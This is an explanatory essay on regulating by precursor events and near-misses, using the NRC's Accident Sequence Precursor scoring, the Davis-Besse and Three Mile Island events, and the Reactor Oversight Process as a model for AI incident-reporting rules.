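# Regulating by precursor events and near-misses instead of catastrophes

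## Why regulators count events that fall short of disaster

Precursor-based regulation means counting, scoring and acting on events that come part of the way to a disaster, instead of waiting for the disaster itself. Nuclear and aviation authorities have worked this way for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects power reactors, has run a formal search for such events since 1979, and Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, credits it with pioneering the field. More recently, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring companies that train the most capable AI models to report certain safety incidents.

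It is debatable whether a method built for reactors carries over to software. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI governance. Critics of the analogy object that AI is general-purpose, hard to detect and quick to change. Hatz answers that a comparison can supply concepts and warnings even when two technologies differ greatly. A drafter needs concepts first, because people often use "precursor", "near-miss" and "leading indicator" interchangeably.

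### Too few disasters to learn from

A regulator who measures safety by counting catastrophes has almost no data. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues to review its 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first systematic estimate of how likely a reactor accident was. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), they observed that the frequency of a low-probability event is by definition hard to obtain from experience. American plants had by then run for several hundred relevant reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without melting a core.

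That evidence was weak. If the true chance of a meltdown is *p* per reactor-year, the chance of getting through *n* reactor-years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 400 reactor-years without a meltdown, a statistician can therefore rule out with 95 percent confidence only rates worse than about 1 in 133. In a fleet of a hundred reactors, that rate would mean a meltdown about every sixteen months. To rule out rates worse than 1 in 10,000, the same fleet would have to run for 300 years without a meltdown. The first accident doesn't narrow the estimate much either, because one meltdown in 400 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 1 in 70 to 1 in 16,000.

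In *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 1999), a policy paper their secretary sent to the agency's staff, the NRC's commissioners accepted that there may be "little or no data" on damage to a reactor core, so analysts have to predict how often it will happen. For some other mishaps, such as accidental overexposure to radiation, a regulator may have data on frequency.

Waiting for serious accidents is expensive and yields little information. The partial meltdown of a Pennsylvania reactor in March 1979 provided a single data point. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island estimated that the accident cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, assuming the owner could refurbish the plant.

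Lesser events are far more common than disasters. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, reviewed the event reports that American nuclear plants filed from 1969 to 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives their totals: 19,400 reports screened, 529 examined in detail, and 169 precursors found, of which 52 were significant, including the meltdown at Three Mile Island. With 169 events, an analyst can see whether a rate is rising and which equipment tends to fail together. But the other 168 events fell short of a meltdown, and the count alone cannot show how closely they are connected with one.

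### The terms, at a swimming pool

The managers of a public swimming pool might rely on a self-closing gate, an alarm in the water and an attendant to keep a small child who wanders in from drowning. Each is a **barrier**, meaning a technical or human safeguard that must fail before harm occurs.

One Monday the pool attendant finds that the latch on the gate has been broken since Friday. No child came near it. The broken latch is a **precursor**, an event or condition that removes some of the safeguards between normal operation and a disaster. If a toddler had walked through the gate on Saturday and the attendant had caught her at the water's edge, that would also have been a **near-miss**, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Some events are both, but the broken latch alone is only a precursor, so a regulator who collects only near-misses would not hear about it.

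The number of days in a season on which the gate failed to latch is an **outcome measure**, a count or rate of things that happened, whereas a file of signed checklists records the procedures people followed. Vietti-Cook draws the same distinction for reactors, where an inspector can ask whether a pump is able to do its job or whether somebody trained the maintenance technician. The count of unlatched days may also serve as a **leading indicator**, a measurement expected to change before the rate of serious harm does. People can call a measurement a leading indicator long before anyone has checked it against drownings.

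Finally, the town could require that the gate latch in 99 of every 100 inspections and let the managers choose a stronger spring, a new hinge or a guard. That would be a **performance standard**, a rule that sets a result and lets the regulated firm decide how to achieve it.

Nuclear reactor regulation follows the same pattern. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists an event of 13 April 1978 at Calvert Cliffs, in Maryland. The plant lost outside power while it was shut down. One emergency diesel generator failed to start, but another started and supplied the safety equipment. The core was undamaged, but the NRC still classes the event as a significant precursor because the plant had lost one barrier and was relying on what remained.

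### Three things a law can do with a precursor

The town could require the pool to report every broken latch, send an inspector whenever the pool reports two in a month, or fine the pool for any broken latch. The same event would have very different legal consequences in each case.

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.73, requires American reactor operators to file event reports. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff screen all of them for potential precursors, as the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains, and discard about 85 percent at the first pass, according to the NRC. A reporting requirement can use a loose definition because the main drawback of an irrelevant report is the time spent on it.

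The NRC also estimates the risk within several days of hearing about an event, and managers use the estimate, among other things, to decide how intensive an inspection should be. The commissioners' policy paper follows similar logic. Vietti-Cook writes in a note that when a plant misses a performance criterion, the inspector should examine the operator's processes and methods to find the root cause. A false alarm here leads to an unnecessary inspection, which is a bigger burden than paperwork but a much smaller one than a penalty.

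Regulators can also write a limit into a regulation or the conditions of a plant's licence, so that crossing it is a breach whether or not anything else goes wrong. A definition that works for reporting may be unfit for this purpose. If every reportable event were a breach, operators would face penalties for many events that the agency's own analysts discard, and for some in which the operators had done nothing wrong. When the NRC assesses a precursor, for example, it counts equipment that was out of service for routine testing or maintenance, because the danger to the core is the same whoever is to blame. A firm that expects a fine for each event it finds also has a reason to look less hard.

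### The NRC's test for a rule about results

Most of the NRC's older rules prescribe equipment, programmes and procedures. By the late 1990s the commissioners wanted more performance standards, and the policy paper that Vietti-Cook circulated lists their four general conditions for a workable standard.

1. A measurable or calculable parameter exists, by which the regulator can follow how the plant and its operator are performing.
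2. The regulator has an objective criterion for judging that parameter, drawn from risk analysis, engineering analysis or past performance.
3. The operator is free to choose the means of meeting the criterion, in a way that rewards better results.
4. The limit sits where missing it, "while undesirable", does not by itself create an immediate safety concern.

*Guidance for Performance-Based Regulation* (Kadambi, 2002) illustrates the approach with emergency diesels. A prescriptive rule would specify maintenance, testing procedures and inspections at precise intervals. A performance-based rule would set a target, such as 95 percent reliability, and leave the operator to decide how to meet it. A plant whose diesels start on 93 of 100 attempts has missed that target, but engineers have time to find out why as long as the grid is supplying power.

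The commissioners put the condition about immediate danger last, but Kadambi puts it first and calls it pre-eminent. The condition is based on *margin*, the distance between performance that meets the criterion and performance that is a real safety concern. Kadambi takes the word "immediate" to mean that time matters too. On this reading, a margin is adequate if someone who discovers that the plant has missed its target can still correct the problem before it becomes serious.

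A rule of this kind about meltdowns, such as "no core damage", easily meets three of the conditions. Investigators can establish whether a core has been damaged, zero is an objective criterion, and operators may achieve it however they like. But the rule leaves no margin, because an operator misses the target only when the disaster happens. The drafter has to set the limit earlier in the chain of events, at a point where some barriers have failed, others still hold, and there is time to restore the failed ones. An event at that point is by definition a precursor. So for a technology whose worst failures are catastrophic, a performance standard has to concern precursors, or quantities such as diesel reliability that govern how often precursors occur.

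Setting the limit further from the disaster gives regulators more margin and more data, but it also weakens the connection to the harm the public fears. A rule about meltdowns would address that harm directly but give no useful warning, while a rule about late maintenance logs would generate warnings every week, few of them useful. The commissioners acknowledged in their paper that it may not be feasible to establish objective criteria in some applications, in which case a performance-based approach is not feasible either. Kadambi expects most workable rules to combine performance-based and prescriptive elements, with prescriptive ones only where necessary.

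### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut the supply of water to a steam generator. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened repeatedly and then stuck open, draining coolant. The operators saw the water level rise in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure. They concluded that the reactor had plenty of water and interfered with the emergency injection that was replacing the lost coolant. Closing a second valve stopped the leak after about twenty minutes. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent power, and nothing serious followed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that both the NRC and the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had investigated, and that a company engineer had warned in an internal memorandum that the same event at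 full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised the same problem, but nobody told the other plants what their operators should do. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, describes what happened there. The two events began almost identically, but the leak at Three Mile Island lasted more than two hours, and the operators cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The cladding failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods. The commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the injection alone.

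In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues had already urged the NRC to give potentially significant precursors, "as they appear", the same kind of analysis as the Reactor Safety Study, with peer review. They also complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not reflect the study's finding that small leaks and human error were important contributors to risk. Their report at first had nearly the opposite effect to the one they wanted, because it criticised the study's statistics so sharply that the commissioners told staff to use its methods with caution. This "had a chilling effect on the staff", a later head of reactor regulation recalls in the NRC's history of the episode. The Three Mile Island accident reversed that. The President's Commission calculated that, on the study's own figures, an accident of this kind was to be expected within the 400 or so reactor-years that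 American plants had already run. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979. *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* (Travers, 1999) attributes the decision to the Lewis report. The NRC's present account also credits the agency's special inquiry into the accident, known as the Rogovin report, which called for systematic evaluation of operating experience across the industry. That report came out in January 1980, so it could have strengthened the programme but could hardly have started it.

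### Two questions

The NRC's own list of precursors gives reason to doubt that Davis-Besse proves precursors predict disasters. NRC analysts later put the chance that the 1977 event would have ended in core damage at about 1 in 1,000, the lowest score that counts as "significant". Between that event and the accident at Three Mile Island, American reactors had ten more significant precursors, eight of them with higher scores. One, at Rancho Seco in California in March 1978, scored about 3 in 10. An analyst who had ranked all eleven in early 1979 would not have put Davis-Besse near the top. It is famous because of the accident that followed, and a precursor is much easier to pick out after a disaster than before. This leaves open whether minor events predict catastrophes well enough to tell a dangerous operator from a safe one.

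Counting precursor events also raises the question of whether a government can base legal action on them, and how much action they can justify. The NRC and Babcock & Wilcox knew about the Davis-Besse event and investigated it, but the lesson still did not reach the control room operators who needed it. That failure is an argument for giving precursors legal force. However, an event that did no harm, and might never have led to any, is an awkward basis for a penalty or an order to stop.

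## How to score an event by its distance from disaster: the nuclear method

Analysts in the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program score each harmless event by estimating how likely it was to end in a damaged reactor core. A score of 1 in 1,000 means that if a thousand plants had the same event, the analysts would expect one to end up with a damaged core. Most scores are much smaller, so the agency writes them as powers of ten, with 10⁻³ for one in a thousand and 10⁻⁶ for one in a million.

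The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁴ the event becomes an "important" precursor, and at 10⁻³ a "significant" one, which the agency takes into account in its annual reports to Congress. Some events have a threshold higher than 10⁻⁶, and that exception kept a transformer fire in Louisiana off the list in 2024.

### From event report to score

The method starts with licensee event reports. An operator files one when, for example, a reactor shuts down automatically or a fault could have stopped a safety system from working. An analyst checks each report against qualitative criteria, assessing each reactor on a site separately. Operators issued 165 reports in 2024, and analysts discarded 141 at this first stage and kept 24 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

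The analyst then classifies the event, because the calculation depends on its type. An initiating event is a disturbance that requires the barriers to work, such as a loss of outside power. For this type, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the probability that the core would have been damaged given the event that occurred. A degraded condition is a period in which a barrier was impaired but not needed. For this type, the analyst calculates the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) caused by the condition over the time it lasted.

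Both numbers come from a plant risk model, which lists the ways a particular reactor could suffer core damage. Each entry starts with a disturbance and follows it through a chain of failures, with a probability for each link. To score an initiating event, the analyst treats the failures that happened as certain, leaves the other links at their usual probabilities, and adds up the probabilities of the chains that end in core damage. For a degraded condition, the analyst compares the plant's risk with and without the fault. The NRC uses standardised models called SPAR models and runs them on software called SAPHIRE.

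If NRC inspectors have already evaluated the risk of a degraded condition while judging the operator's conduct, ASP analysts normally adopt that result. They run their own analysis when there was an initiating event, when several faults overlapped, or when the inspectors produced no risk figure, for instance because the operator had done nothing wrong.

The 2023 failure of an emergency diesel generator at Sequoyah, a two-reactor plant in Tennessee, shows why the programme needs its own analysis. Inspectors made a preliminary finding against the operator, but the NRC later concluded that there had been no performance deficiency. It found a minor violation over maintenance instructions but could not attribute the generator's failure to it. The inspection process therefore ended without a final risk evaluation. ASP analysts did their own evaluation and calculated 1 × 10⁻⁵ for one reactor and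 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the other, so both went on the list.

Such cases have become more common. Hunter reports that inspectors' findings accounted for 69 percent of precursors over the ten years to 2016, but 51 percent over the ten years to 2024. An agency that counted only its inspectors' more serious findings would now miss about half of the precursors.

### Scoring a loss of power

A simplified example, with invented figures, shows how the calculation works for an initiating event. After a reactor shuts down, its fuel goes on giving off heat, and pumps have to keep carrying that heat away. Suppose a storm cuts a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency diesels fails to start. The second diesel has a 0.05 chance of failing. If it does fail, the plant still has a pump that runs on steam instead of electricity, which also has a 0.05 chance of failing. If both fail, engineers may yet restore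 power in time, and there is a 0.1 chance that they won't. The conditional core damage probability is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00025, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

That is 1 chance in 4,000, enough to make the event an important precursor.

The second diesel may well have started at once in the real event. The analyst still uses its ordinary failure rate, because if every success were treated as certain, every event that ended safely would score zero.

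The event can fall into any of the three categories, depending on how many failures the analyst takes as given. The figures are again illustrative and assume that no higher threshold applies at this plant.

| What has failed | What must still fail | CCDP | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside power | Both diesels, steam pump, power recovery | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | Precursor |
| Outside power, one diesel | Other diesel, steam pump, power recovery | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | Important |
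| Outside power, both diesels | Steam pump, power recovery | 5 × 10⁻³ | Significant |

Each lost diesel generator multiplies the score by 20. The method measures an event's distance from disaster by how many barriers were left and how dependable they were.

The multiplication also assumes that the barriers fail independently. Two diesels of the same make, maintained by the same crew, may share a fault, so if one fails, the other is more likely to fail too. If the analyst raised the second diesel's chance of failing from 0.05 to 0.2 for that reason, the score in the storm example would rise to 10⁻³ and the event would become significant, even though the event itself had not changed.

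Real scores are often lower because plants usually have more safeguards left. On 24 July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost outside power and shut down automatically. The emergency diesels and the backup pumps that feed the steam generators started. ASP analysts scored the event at 4 × 10⁻⁶.

### Scoring a fault that nothing called on

Eight of the ten precursors of 2024 involved no disturbance. In each, someone found that a piece of safety equipment would not, or might not, have worked, and that the plant had been running in that state for weeks or months.

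Suppose, once more with invented figures, that a reactor's core damage frequency is normally 10⁻⁵ a year, or 1 chance in 100,000. A faulty valve doubles this to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and three months go by before the operator finds and repairs it. The increase in core damage probability is

(2 × 10⁻⁵ − 1 × 10⁻⁵) per year × 0.25 year = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

The subtraction removes the risk the plant would have faced without the fault. The remaining risk grows the longer the fault lasts, and at this rate the fault becomes a precursor after a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. An operator who tests the valve every month and repairs it promptly will stay below the threshold, but one who tests it once a year may exceed it.

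The duration is often the hardest part to establish, because nobody can tell that a standby machine is broken until they try to use it. At the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan, a diesel failed to reach the right frequency in a test on 21 May 2024, and the operator at first blamed corroded connections. It failed in the same way on 23 July. The cause this time was a digital control component, which had probably caused the May failure too. The NRC's risk analyst therefore counted the diesel as degraded from the first failed test until the repair and used an exposure time of 63 days, which still gave a result below 10⁻⁶.

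Very short exposures tend not to count as precursors, however alarming they sound. On 13 May 2024 a control-room operator at Watts Bar, in Tennessee, mistakenly closed a valve and disabled one train of the system that removes leftover heat from the reactor. The other train was already out of service for maintenance, so the plant had neither train working for four minutes, until the operator reopened the valve. Inspectors judged the lapse to be of very low safety significance, and ASP analysts accepted their judgement.

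Faults that overlap in time, which the NRC calls "windowed" events, need separate treatment. Analysts search the other event reports for them before accepting a low score. If a function has two backups, each with a 0.05 chance of failing, the chance of losing both is 0.0025. With one backup broken, it rises to 0.05, and with both broken, it is 1. Two faults therefore add about ten times as much risk when they overlap as when they happen at different times.

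An analyst who scored every report in isolation would miss the combined risk of several faults at one plant. South Texas filed five reports between January and July 2024 about faults in its chilled water and emergency injection systems. When a relief valve at the same site was also found inoperable, the analysts reassessed the earlier faults together with the valve. Their preliminary score for the valve, for a one-year exposure, was 3 × 10⁻⁶.

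### The fire that did not count

On 21 March 2024 a main transformer at the Waterford nuclear plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire damaged a second transformer, so one train of safety equipment lost its outside power and ran on a diesel generator. The fire brigade took 41 minutes to put the fire out. Meanwhile, the valves that control the flow of water to the steam generators had switched to manual control. They let through too much water, which lowered the temperature and pressure of the reactor's cooling system until it triggered an emergency injection signal. Pressure recovered before the pumps injected any water.

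NRC analysts put the fire's conditional core damage probability at 6 × 10⁻⁶. That is six times the usual threshold, but they ruled that the fire was not a precursor because the threshold for initiating events varies by plant and was higher at this one.

The benchmark is an event in which the plant loses both the condenser, which turns used steam back into water, and the normal supply of water to the steam generators, and cannot recover either, but all of its safety equipment is in working order. Analysts calculate the probability of core damage from this event at each plant. An initiating event there counts as a precursor only if its own probability of core damage is at least that high and at least 10⁻⁶. Waterford's benchmark is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, three times the score of the fire. The NRC has used this threshold since 1988 to exclude uncomplicated shutdowns, which are fairly common and mostly carry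 little risk.

This is a sensible way to save analysts' time, but it has odd results. The fire at Waterford, at 6 × 10⁻⁶, is not on the list of precursors, although the loss of power at South Texas, at only 4 × 10⁻⁶, is. A degraded condition at Waterford that accumulated 6 × 10⁻⁶ would have counted, because the threshold for degraded conditions is 10⁻⁶ at every plant. And since the benchmark is itself a probability of core damage, it is highest, and therefore most lenient, at the plants that cope worst with losing their normal cooling.

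This matters little in a research programme, especially one that publishes its reasons for rejecting an event, as Hunter does in an appendix. It would matter in a rule with penalties, because an operator could fairly ask why it had to answer for an event when its neighbour did not have to answer for one that scored higher. Someone drafting such a rule could screen out routine events first and then apply one numerical threshold to the rest.

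### Ten precursors in 2024, and 74 in a decade

Analysts found nine precursors among the events they examined from the 2024 reports. The tenth precursor was a failed diesel generator at Waterford, for which the operator had issued no event report. Inspectors found the failure, and its rating was still preliminary when Hunter's report was published.

The nine come from only eight event reports, because a faulty diesel generator at Susquehanna, in Pennsylvania, was counted once for each of the two reactors there. Three of the ten precursors were at South Texas, which had only one on record in all earlier years. For seven of the ten, the official result is the inspectors' rating, which places the event between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ without giving an exact figure.

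Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, were important precursors and account for about 65 percent of the total risk from all 74. On average, each of these two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72.

This is why a raw count of precursors misleads. An operator with five precursors of 2 × 10⁻⁶ each has run a total risk of 10⁻⁵, while an operator with a single event like the storm in the example above, at 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, has run 25 times as much. Ranking the two by number of precursors would make the first operator look five times worse. Over the whole decade, removing the two important events would cut the count by less than 3 percent but the risk by almost two-thirds.

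The NRC therefore also publishes a risk index, which combines the scores of all precursors into an average risk per plant for each year. A degraded condition adds to the index for as long as it lasts, whereas the count includes it as a single event. But two events make up most of the index's total, so changes in the index depend largely on whether a rare event happened that year and how well the analysts modelled it.

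Neither measure shows much change over the decade. Hunter tested the count and eight subgroups for trends and found only one, a barely statistically significant decline among boiling-water reactors. Even if nothing had changed, nine independent tests at that significance level would produce at least one apparent trend more than a third of the time. The index had no significant trend.

Hunter concludes from the absence of any increase that operators' risk management is working and that the NRC's oversight remains effective, but the figures are not enough to support this. The trend could also be flat under an ineffective regulator, and two important precursors in ten years are too few to show whether such events are becoming more or less frequent.

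The count is better at showing which equipment is failing. Six of the ten precursors in 2024 involved an emergency diesel generator or the ventilation of its room. Hunter counts 16 diesel precursors over three years, equal to the programme's highest three-year total, from 1990 to 1992. This increase would hardly have changed the risk index. It is not statistically significant over the decade, but an agency can ask operators about their diesels without significance at the 5 percent level.

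The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published on 16 June 2026, has the current counts for anyone writing a rule. There appear to have been no significant precursors, the most serious category. The NRC considers significant precursors for its *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and it found no event at a commercial power plant that met the criteria for that report.

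### Davis-Besse, 2002

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve stuck open in 1977, had a more dangerous event in 2002, which analysts scored only after the danger had passed. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) ranks the 2002 event among the most serious nuclear safety events in American history.

Metal nozzles pass through the head of a reactor vessel, the heavy steel lid above the core, to connect the control rods to their drives. Engineers knew that these nozzles could crack, and worried mostly that a crack would run all the way around one and the pressure inside would eject it. The NRC had to decide whether Davis-Besse could delay a shutdown. In 2004 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency's process for that decision lacked credibility and that its oversight had not given an accurate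 picture of safety at the plant.

Davis-Besse shut down for refuelling on 16 February 2002, and the work included an inspection of the nozzles, according to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. In March it emerged that boric acid from the cooling water had eaten through the structural steel in one area of the vessel head, leaving only the stainless steel lining, which was about 9.5 millimetres thick. The NRC explains that the lining resists the acid but was not designed to hold the vessel together. If it had given way, the reactor would have started losing its coolant.

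The plant's emergency cooling system, designed for that situation, was also in doubt. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, drew attention to a July 2003 NRC finding that the system had serious defects and might not have worked properly. So the corrosion had made an accident more likely at a time when the plant was less able to cope with one.

There had been signs. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that workers had to clean the air coolers in the containment building nine times in 1999, after several years in which the coolers had needed none. The deposits were reddish-brown, which the operator, FirstEnergy, attributed to corrosion in the coolers themselves. FirstEnergy later acknowledged that its people had recognised the various problems, "but no collective significance was recognised". A senior NRC official said that finding the problem earlier would have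 prevented damage on that scale.

Analysts could not look up the corrosion in the risk model, because they needed to know how likely the lining had been to burst and nobody had studied that. Before they could score it, the NRC commissioned experiments, examined the cracks in the lining, modelled its strength and had an outside panel review the work. Baranowsky (2004) sent out the result for comment in *Transmittal of Preliminary Davis-Besse ASP Analysis for Internal and Licensee Peer Review* in September 2004, two and a half years after the corrosion was discovered. The analysts had scored several conditions together over the year before the shutdown, including the corroded head, the cracked nozzles, and loose debris and unsuitable coatings in the containment building.

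The combined score was 6 in 1,000. Baranowsky, who ran the branch that did the analysis, said in an NRC press release that this preliminary figure made the event a significant precursor, the highest category, which the agency had used for 18 events since 1979. The press release also said that the score was the chance of damage to the core, not of a release of radioactivity, which the containment building was meant to prevent.

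Some of the delay was normal for the programme. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, a later paper by Reyes for the NRC's commissioners, describes analyses of events from fiscal years 2003 and 2004 alongside a search of the 2005 events for significant precursors only. But a faster programme would not have caught the corrosion, because ASP analysts work from events that someone has already recognised, and nobody at the plant or the NRC recognised this one until March 2002.

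### What the risk model leaves out

The main criticism of the method is that a score can't reflect risks missing from the model behind it, and Davis-Besse is the strongest evidence for this. If the model contains no chain of failures that starts with a corroding vessel head, the corrosion adds nothing to the risk estimate. The NRC states in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* that this type of degradation was unforeseen.

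The 2024 report includes a less dramatic example. In July of that year, a failed component put an emergency diesel generator at Calvert Cliffs, in Maryland, out of action for nine days. Analysts calculated that this raised the probability of core damage by 10⁻⁷, counting internal faults, high winds and earthquakes. Hunter acknowledges that the model for that reactor leaves out internal fires and floods, but does not expect including them to produce new insights.

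The reply is reasonable for this event. Fires and floods would have had to add nine times as much risk as all other hazards combined to bring the score up to 10⁻⁶, and the diesel was back in service within the 14 days that the plant's operating limits allow. But the reply is weak as a general defence, because it relies on an expectation about risk that nobody had calculated. The NRC included internal fires when it evaluated faults at Hatch, D.C. Cook, Grand Gulf and Monticello in the same year. Two plants with the same fault may therefore get different scores partly because one has a more complete model, and the operator with the less complete model will tend to look safer.

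Assumptions about people cause similar problems. At Grand Gulf, in Mississippi, an emergency cooling pump cut out during a test in September 2024. The NRC's analyst assumed that the fault might have been there for a year, gave the operators credit for being able to restart the pump, and estimated an increase in risk of 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year. A result 25% higher would have reached the threshold for a precursor. Probably no one can estimate to within 25% how reliably a crew would restart a pump during a power failure, so the choice of assumption can decide whether an event close to the threshold counts as a precursor.

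The best reply to the criticism is that when analysts come across a failure missing from the model, they can study it and add it, as they did with the lining at Davis-Besse. Hunter reports that the latest review found no new ways for components to fail and no change in the likelihood or impact of accident sequences. If the models had large gaps, we would expect some of the event reports to reveal them.

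That is real evidence, but it covers frequent failures much better than rare ones. A type of failure that appears once in 25 years will often be absent from a ten-year review, and it may also be hard to recognise beforehand. *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a paper for the US Department of Energy, compares Davis-Besse with the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle disasters. In hindsight, earlier O-ring damage and foam debris strikes on the shuttles were obvious predictors. The paper finds the warnings at Davis-Besse much less obviously related to the outcome and treats the corrosion as more of a first-of-a-kind event, particularly for an agency that tends to look at specific components in specific reactor designs.

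A regulator can reduce the problem by requiring reports of events that the model doesn't cover. Operators must report a disabled safety system even if no analyst has estimated the probability of what disabled it, so the NRC can learn of an event whose cause is missing from the catalogue. If the law required reports only of events that score above 10⁻⁶, operators would have to run the model first, and the people who could add missing failures to it would never learn of them.

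## How to attach consequences to a score: reactor oversight

No one is obliged to act on a precursor score alone. The NRC links measurements to action through its Reactor Oversight Process, which places every operating reactor in a performance category and sets the amount of inspection accordingly. In April 2000, the process replaced a system of appraisals that had a reputation for being inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

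### Two inputs, four colours

The NRC draws on two kinds of evidence. *Performance indicators* are counts and rates that operators report, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. *Inspection findings* are failings that the NRC attributes to the operator. The agency groups both under seven "cornerstones": initiating events, the systems that respond to them, the physical barriers around the fuel, emergency preparedness, radiation safety for workers, radiation safety for the public, and protection against sabotage. Inspectors concentrate on what the indicators don't cover.

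Each indicator and finding gets a colour. For a finding about reactor safety, the colour comes from the Significance Determination Process, in which analysts estimate how much the fault raised the frequency of core damage, averaged over a year. The verbal descriptions below come from the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025).

| Colour | Significance | Added core damage frequency, per year |
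|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Below 10⁻⁶ |
| White | Low to moderate | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Yellow | Substantial | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Red | High | Above 10⁻⁴ |

White starts at the same number as the precursor threshold for degraded conditions, so precursor analysts can usually adopt the inspectors' result. But some White findings have nothing to do with core damage. Hunter mentions one from 2024, about security at the Millstone plant, that the precursor programme left out for that reason. The NRC has no core damage figure for a weak security plan or a badly run emergency drill, so it grades them against set criteria. A White finding can therefore reflect either a calculated risk or a judgement that the problem is comparably serious.

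### The action matrix

The NRC then looks up its response in a table called the action matrix. The plant's colours determine which column of responses applies. The cornerstones belong to three performance areas (reactor safety, radiation safety and security), and until January 2026 the column depended partly on the number of White inputs within one area.

| Column | Inputs until January 2026 | Inputs since | Response |
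|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All Green | All Green | Routine inspection |
| 2 | One or two White in an area | White, however many | Extra inspection of causes and corrections |
| 3 | Three White, or one Yellow, in an area | One Yellow | Broader inspection, including safety culture |
| 4 | Several Yellow, or one Red | Unchanged | Still closer oversight and a review by senior managers |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Unchanged | Shutdown |

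Most of these consequences are inspections, which cost the operator money because the NRC bills a plant for the hours its inspectors spend there. The agency may depart from the matrix if it thinks the prescribed response is wrong for a particular plant.

Few plants now leave Column 1. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in Column 1 for 2025 and the other five in Column 2. The five were Hope Creek, V.C. Summer, the second reactor at South Texas and both reactors at Watts Bar. Only two plants have dropped to Column 3 since 2016. These are good results if the measurements are sound, but they don't show which of the 90 reactors in Column 1 is most likely to have trouble next year.

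### A cracked fuel line in South Carolina

Newsday (2023) reports that cracks and leaks had turned up at least five times in two decades in the emergency diesel's fuel line at the V.C. Summer plant. In October 2023 the NRC issued a preliminary Yellow finding against the owner, Dominion Energy, for failing to deal with them. A single Yellow finding would have put the plant in Column 3.

The operator can dispute the analysis while the colour is still preliminary. Dominion showed that the generator, even with its defective fuel line, could have run for six hours in an emergency. That lowered the estimated risk, because engineers would have had more time to restore outside power. The NRC lowered the finding to White in late December. The head of the agency's regional office said the finding did not indicate an immediate risk, according to Nuclear News' *Summer's inoperable diesel leads to NRC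 safety finding* (2024).

Under the matrix, a White finding leads to a supplemental inspection. Inspectors check whether the operator has understood why the fault arose, looked for it elsewhere and fixed it. If they are satisfied, they close the finding and the plant can return to routine inspection. The Waterford plant in Louisiana resolved its issues of low safety significance during 2025 and finished the year in the top category.

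The fuel line never failed in an accident. The NRC acted on the line's condition, as a precursor-based regulator should, and based its response on an estimate of risk. But the estimate changed by one colour when the operator produced new evidence, so the procedure for contesting a score may matter as much to a plant as the thresholds do.

### Sequoyah: a risk without a fault

Dominion argued about the size of the risk. The Sequoyah case depended instead on whether the operator had done anything wrong. A generator failure at that Tennessee plant went on the precursor list without a matching inspection finding.

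On 19 September 2023 the plant's staff started a scheduled 24-hour test of the generator. About four and a half hours in, alarms went off for high crankcase pressure and then for low cooling water, and the operators stopped the engine immediately. NRC analysts traced the failure to an exhaust valve that had come loose in one of the cylinders.

An inspection finding requires a *performance deficiency*, which means that the operator failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the cause. In March 2024, the NRC wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which runs the Sequoyah plant, alleging that it had not established and maintained adequate maintenance procedures (*Sequoyah, Units 1 and 2*). The NRC gave the finding a preliminary rating above Green.

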